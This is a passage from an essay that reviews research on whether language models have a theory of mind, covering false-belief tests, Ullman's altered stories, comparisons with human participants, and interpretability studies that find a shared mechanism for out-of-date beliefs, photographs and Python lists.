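The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the prompt asked what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% for the transparent bag. Some of the stories are also awkward. The last one says that neither John nor Mark knows what happened while they were away, and a reader could take this to mean that Mark has forgotten moving the cat.

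Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, nobody should report that it is 99% successful at multiplication. The failure suggests it memorised the easy products.

Kosinski replies that eight stories based on two of the forty tasks can't show how often a model fails. A model may also fail for some unrelated reason. Kosinski gives the example of poor children who failed an old intelligence test because they didn't know the word "regatta", and GPT-3.5 might similarly not have understood the word "transparent".

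Both points are fair, but Kosinski's later results support Ullman on the older models. GPT-3-davinci-003 lost two thirds of its score when Kosinski added true-belief controls, which include a trusted informant much like Ullman's. The missing word can't explain that drop, because the informant stories don't mention transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparency story a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That is a gap in common sense about seeing, which is closer to the concept of belief than a missing word would be.

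### People fail some of them too

Ullman assumed that the changes wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this as part of a study with 1,907 people, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B all scored close to perfect on the standard false-belief stories, including new ones written for the study.

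According to the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), about 50 people answered each of 15 stories, which included four of Ullman's alterations. People did badly when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the container instead of in it. They did well when someone had phoned the absent character and when the question was about the person who moved the object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the two alterations on which people did badly, and also the one with the phone call.

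The first two changes are therefore poor evidence against the models, and they may not have a clear right answer. Someone who left orange juice in a glass-fronted cabinet might well walk towards the cabinet before noticing the carton elsewhere. People had little trouble with the phone call version, in which the character knows about the move before coming home.

GPT-4's failure on the phone call seems to conflict with Kosinski's results, since a task in that study counted as solved only if GPT-4 answered the informant stories correctly. But in Kosinski's version, Mark calls at the end of the story to say that the cat is now in the box. In the altered stories, the call comes before the move, and the story later says that the character doesn't know what happened while they were away. GPT-4 may have given too much weight to that later sentence. People read the same sentence and still answered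 correctly, so the wording does not fully excuse the error. A tester could separate the two possible causes by moving the call in one version and deleting the sentence in another.

Later models had trouble with more complicated stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which a program generated stories with people entering, leaving, talking and moving things. GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. But the program searched for stories that models would find hard, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models would fail on ordinary ones.

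### Curtains and caution

Strachan and colleagues also used stories about faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing the relevant facts. In one, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 scored well below people on this test, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, was nearly perfect.

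Both results were misleading. Nearly all of GPT-4's wrong answers were that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. LLaMA2-70B had benefited because the correct answer was always "no".

The researchers then wrote new versions in which the speaker's words suggested knowledge, ignorance, or neither. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same way when the speaker seemed to know as when the story gave no hint, so its perfect score had come largely from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

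This is method variance large enough to reverse a ranking. False-belief tests have the same weakness when they leave out stories in which the belief is true.

### Saying what someone believes and using it

To answer the question about Sally's marble, a model already has to predict an action, because it must say where she will look. But the story is so familiar that a model could learn the answer without connecting beliefs to actions in general. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) tested this connection in other settings and found that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but struggled to turn this into a suitable action, according to the summary by Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

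*SimpleToM* (2024) uses short everyday stories to test separately whether a model can identify what a character is aware of, predict what the character will do and judge whether the behaviour was reasonable. Suppose a sealed carton of milk has gone sour and a shopper takes it to the till. A model might correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour, but then predict that she will complain to the cashier instead of paying. *SimpleToM* reports a "jarring gap" between stating mental states and using them to predict or judge behaviour, and large differences between types of story.

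The gap is a serious problem for the claim that a model understands false belief, because acting on the belief is half of the concept. The questions about whether behaviour was reasonable are weaker evidence, since a model could know exactly what the shopper believes and still think she should have checked the date on the carton.

Tests of newer models could go further and require the model to create a belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether models can do this through planning and action. This task is closer to generating an example of a concept than to classifying one, and it is much harder to do by recalling how the marble story ends.

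### Out-of-date beliefs, photographs and lists

Looking inside the models could show whether they represent beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes could read from a model's activations whether a belief was true or false from different characters' points of view. Changing those representations greatly changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks, so the model probably used the information.

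*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes part of a possible mechanism. In this account, the model attaches a marker to a stored fact, such as an object's location, and puts a copy of the marker at the later point in the text where it will need the fact. It then finds the fact by matching the two markers. Another signal, which depends on whether one character can see what another does, controls whether a change becomes part of the first character's belief. The right answer in Sally's case depends on nearly the same condition.

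But the signal might concern something broader than belief, such as whether any representation is out of date. Suppose someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane. Asking where the truck is in the photograph has the same structure as the question about Sally but doesn't involve anyone's mind, so it is a good source of discriminant evidence.

Sahin and colleagues compared stories about beliefs, stories about photographs and short Python programs. All three tasks require the model to work out whether something still has its old value. In Python, "b = a.copy()" makes b a separate copy of the list a, so b stays the same when a changes. With "b = a", both names refer to one list, so b changes too.

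The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B-it. They copied the output of each attention head, a part of the model that carries information from earlier words to later ones, from one prompt into another and measured how far this moved the model towards the predicted answer. One group of heads, mostly in the middle-to-late layers, affected the answer when the belief went from up to date to out of date. A later group affected which place the model named. The two patterns of effects correlated at only .21.

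The first group of heads was nearly the same in all three tasks. Its pattern for beliefs correlated at .76 with its pattern for photographs and at .87 with its pattern for Python. The low correlation between the two groups of heads suggests that using the same method throughout doesn't alone explain these high correlations.

Next, the researchers took 22 heads that had mattered in the belief stories. For each task, they calculated how the heads' output differed between out-of-date and up-to-date cases, then added this difference while the model read a belief story. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the other answer, compared with adding a random change of the same size. The movement is measured in the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

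| Source of the change | Effect on belief stories |
|---|---|
| Belief stories | 20.9 |
| Photograph stories | 23.2 |
| Python programs | 15.6 |
| Same changes, shuffled among the heads | Less than 1 |

On the belief stories, the change taken from photographs worked slightly better than the one taken from beliefs. The change taken from beliefs transferred less well. It had 68% as much effect on the photograph stories as the change taken from photographs, and 36% as much effect on the Python programs as the change taken from programs. So the tasks share a mechanism, but probably not all of it.

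*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also proposes a shared mechanism. Sahin and colleagues accept that they may have missed parts of the model that deal only with beliefs. They used simple stories, with one change and two possible places, and did not test the heads on Sclar and colleagues' harder stories.

### What separates a belief from a photograph

A general mechanism doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. People could also use a general skill, such as noticing that information is out of date, to reason about beliefs. The finding also counts against simple recall, because a memorised ending to a Sally story would not explain an effect that carries over to Python.

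However, beliefs and photographs change for different reasons. If Bob phones Alice to say that her favourite food truck has moved to Juniper Lane, and she believes him, she will go to Juniper Lane, even though the photograph still shows the truck on Elm Avenue. A model that treated Alice's belief like a photograph, fixed at the moment she last saw the truck, would wrongly predict that she goes to Elm Avenue.

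GPT-4 made this kind of mistake about the orange juice. That is weak evidence that it used the mechanism found in Qwen, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4's activations to check. Qwen's stories also included a simple case of testimony, in which Alice rings a friend about her new hair colour. Researchers could still give an open model pairs of stories in which the same phone call changes the right answer about a belief but not about a photograph, and check whether the 22 heads respond to the call only when the question is about Alice.

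General reading skill is harder to rule out. Kosinski's factual questions check that a model has followed the story, but a model that can say where the cat is may still lose track of who knows about it. Nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes, add to the problem. Street, Siy and colleagues tested these in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 beat people at six levels of nesting. That may reflect the model's ability to refer back to the text more than a better grasp of belief.

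Word statistics are another rival explanation for correct answers. Hu and colleagues point out that a model might answer that a fork is in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Kosinski's reversed stories guard against this shortcut. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a broader check that uses the probabilities GPT-3 gives to the possible answers to predict what people will say. If these probabilities completely explained people's answers, experience of language alone might be enough for the task. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-3 did poorly at matching or explaining people's behaviour.

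### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because "has theory of mind" can mean either that a model gives the same answers as people or that it uses the same computation to reach them. Studies that favour the models mostly compare answers, while studies with altered stories are mostly meant to show that the computation is different, so both can be right.

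They prefer the second meaning. Their example is the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm whenever it detects a red dot. This wouldn't show that the robot recognised itself, or that the test was useless for children. Ullman had already used similar reasoning against Kosinski's suggestion that anyone who accepts false-belief tests for children should accept them for machines. As with keystones, a test can be valid for children without being valid for models.

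Hu and colleagues also warn about "training away", a form of contamination in which a company trains a model on each failure that researchers find. They recommend open models, which stay the same after release. They don't treat every failure as meaningful, because harder stories also require more memory and knowledge of the physical world.

Kosinski defends the behavioural view with a version of the duck test, and adds that a machine that tracks beliefs well will be useful or dangerous whether or not its understanding is genuine. Kosinski also asks readers to imagine replacing every neuron in a person's brain with a device that does the same job. If the replica still has a theory of mind, nothing in principle prevents a machine from having one. This is a persuasive argument that machines could have a theory of mind, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 has one, and Kosinski leaves that question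 to the reader.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that newer models may have been explicitly trained on false-belief tasks. They predict that such training would make a model attribute false beliefs where there are none, as in the transparent-container stories. People made the same mistake without such training, so the mistake alone can't establish its cause. Their broader recommendation to build a case from several kinds of evidence is sounder.

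Requiring the same computation is difficult because psychologists don't know which computation people use. According to Hu and colleagues, people may work backwards from a theory of how beliefs cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or respond more directly to visible cues. Brain studies have found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which suggests some specialisation. Sahin and colleagues did not find this specialisation in Qwen. Samuel reports behavioural results that fit specialised processes in people, but adds that practice could also explain them.

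A more workable requirement is that the computation be general. A model's method for tracking false beliefs should respond to anything that affects a person's information, such as a closed door, a window or a phone call, but it need not be the method humans use.

### Putting the results side by side

The table compares three concepts across the methods. A dash means that these studies give no result for that combination.

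| Method | Belief is false | Belief is true | Photograph is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stories and controls | Near-perfect by 2023 | GPT-4 mostly right, GPT-3.5 often wrong | — |
| Altered stories | — | GPT-4 wrong after an early phone call, people right | — |
| Applying the belief | Worse than stating it | — | — |
| Probes | Linear probes can read it | Linear probes can read it | — |
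| Interventions | Change the answer | Change the answer | Change the answer, largely through the same heads |

The methods agree most on the simplest cases. Models answer the standard stories correctly, and some models contain a signal that affects those answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attributed false beliefs to characters who had the right information, and LLaMA2-70B similarly attributed ignorance to speakers who seemed to know. These errors suggest that the older models relied too much on the usual plot, in which somebody doesn't know something.

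The empty cells matter because most of the discriminant evidence would go there. If a model did equally badly on altered stories about photographs, its trouble would be with following complicated stories, not with understanding belief. It would also help to know whether models that can state what a photograph shows have trouble using that information to decide where to go.

The rows also cover different models. The results on altered stories come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, and those on attention heads come from Qwen and Gemma. These results therefore can't show whether the models with the clearest internal signal also do best on the phone call task.

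### Older and current models

The evidence on GPT-3.5 supports little more than the claim that it could answer standard false-belief stories, because it failed too many of the true-belief controls. GPT-4 could answer both the stories and the controls in Kosinski's format. The claim that it applied the concept reliably is much harder to defend, since it failed a type of story that people handled well and had trouble using beliefs to choose actions.

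The interventions on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 support the claim that these models internally represent out-of-date information in general, but only for simple stories. There is no good evidence that any of these models has a capacity specific to belief. The Qwen results count somewhat against such a capacity, though a model could understand false belief without it.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of 2026, so GPT-4's mistakes are not evidence that current models make the same ones. GPT-4 and two weaker models were already near-perfect on the standard stories in 2023, and it would be surprising if current models were worse, which supports the narrowest claim. Whether current models apply the concept reliably is an open question. Passing Ullman's original eight stories can no longer settle it, because the stories have been public since 2023 and models may have trained on them,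 though a failure would still be informative.

New stories would provide a fairer test if they varied who saw the object being moved, who was told about it and whether those people believed what they were told, and if human participants answered the same questions. The tester should also include stories about photographs taken before the move, because a photograph, unlike a person, cannot be told that the object has moved.
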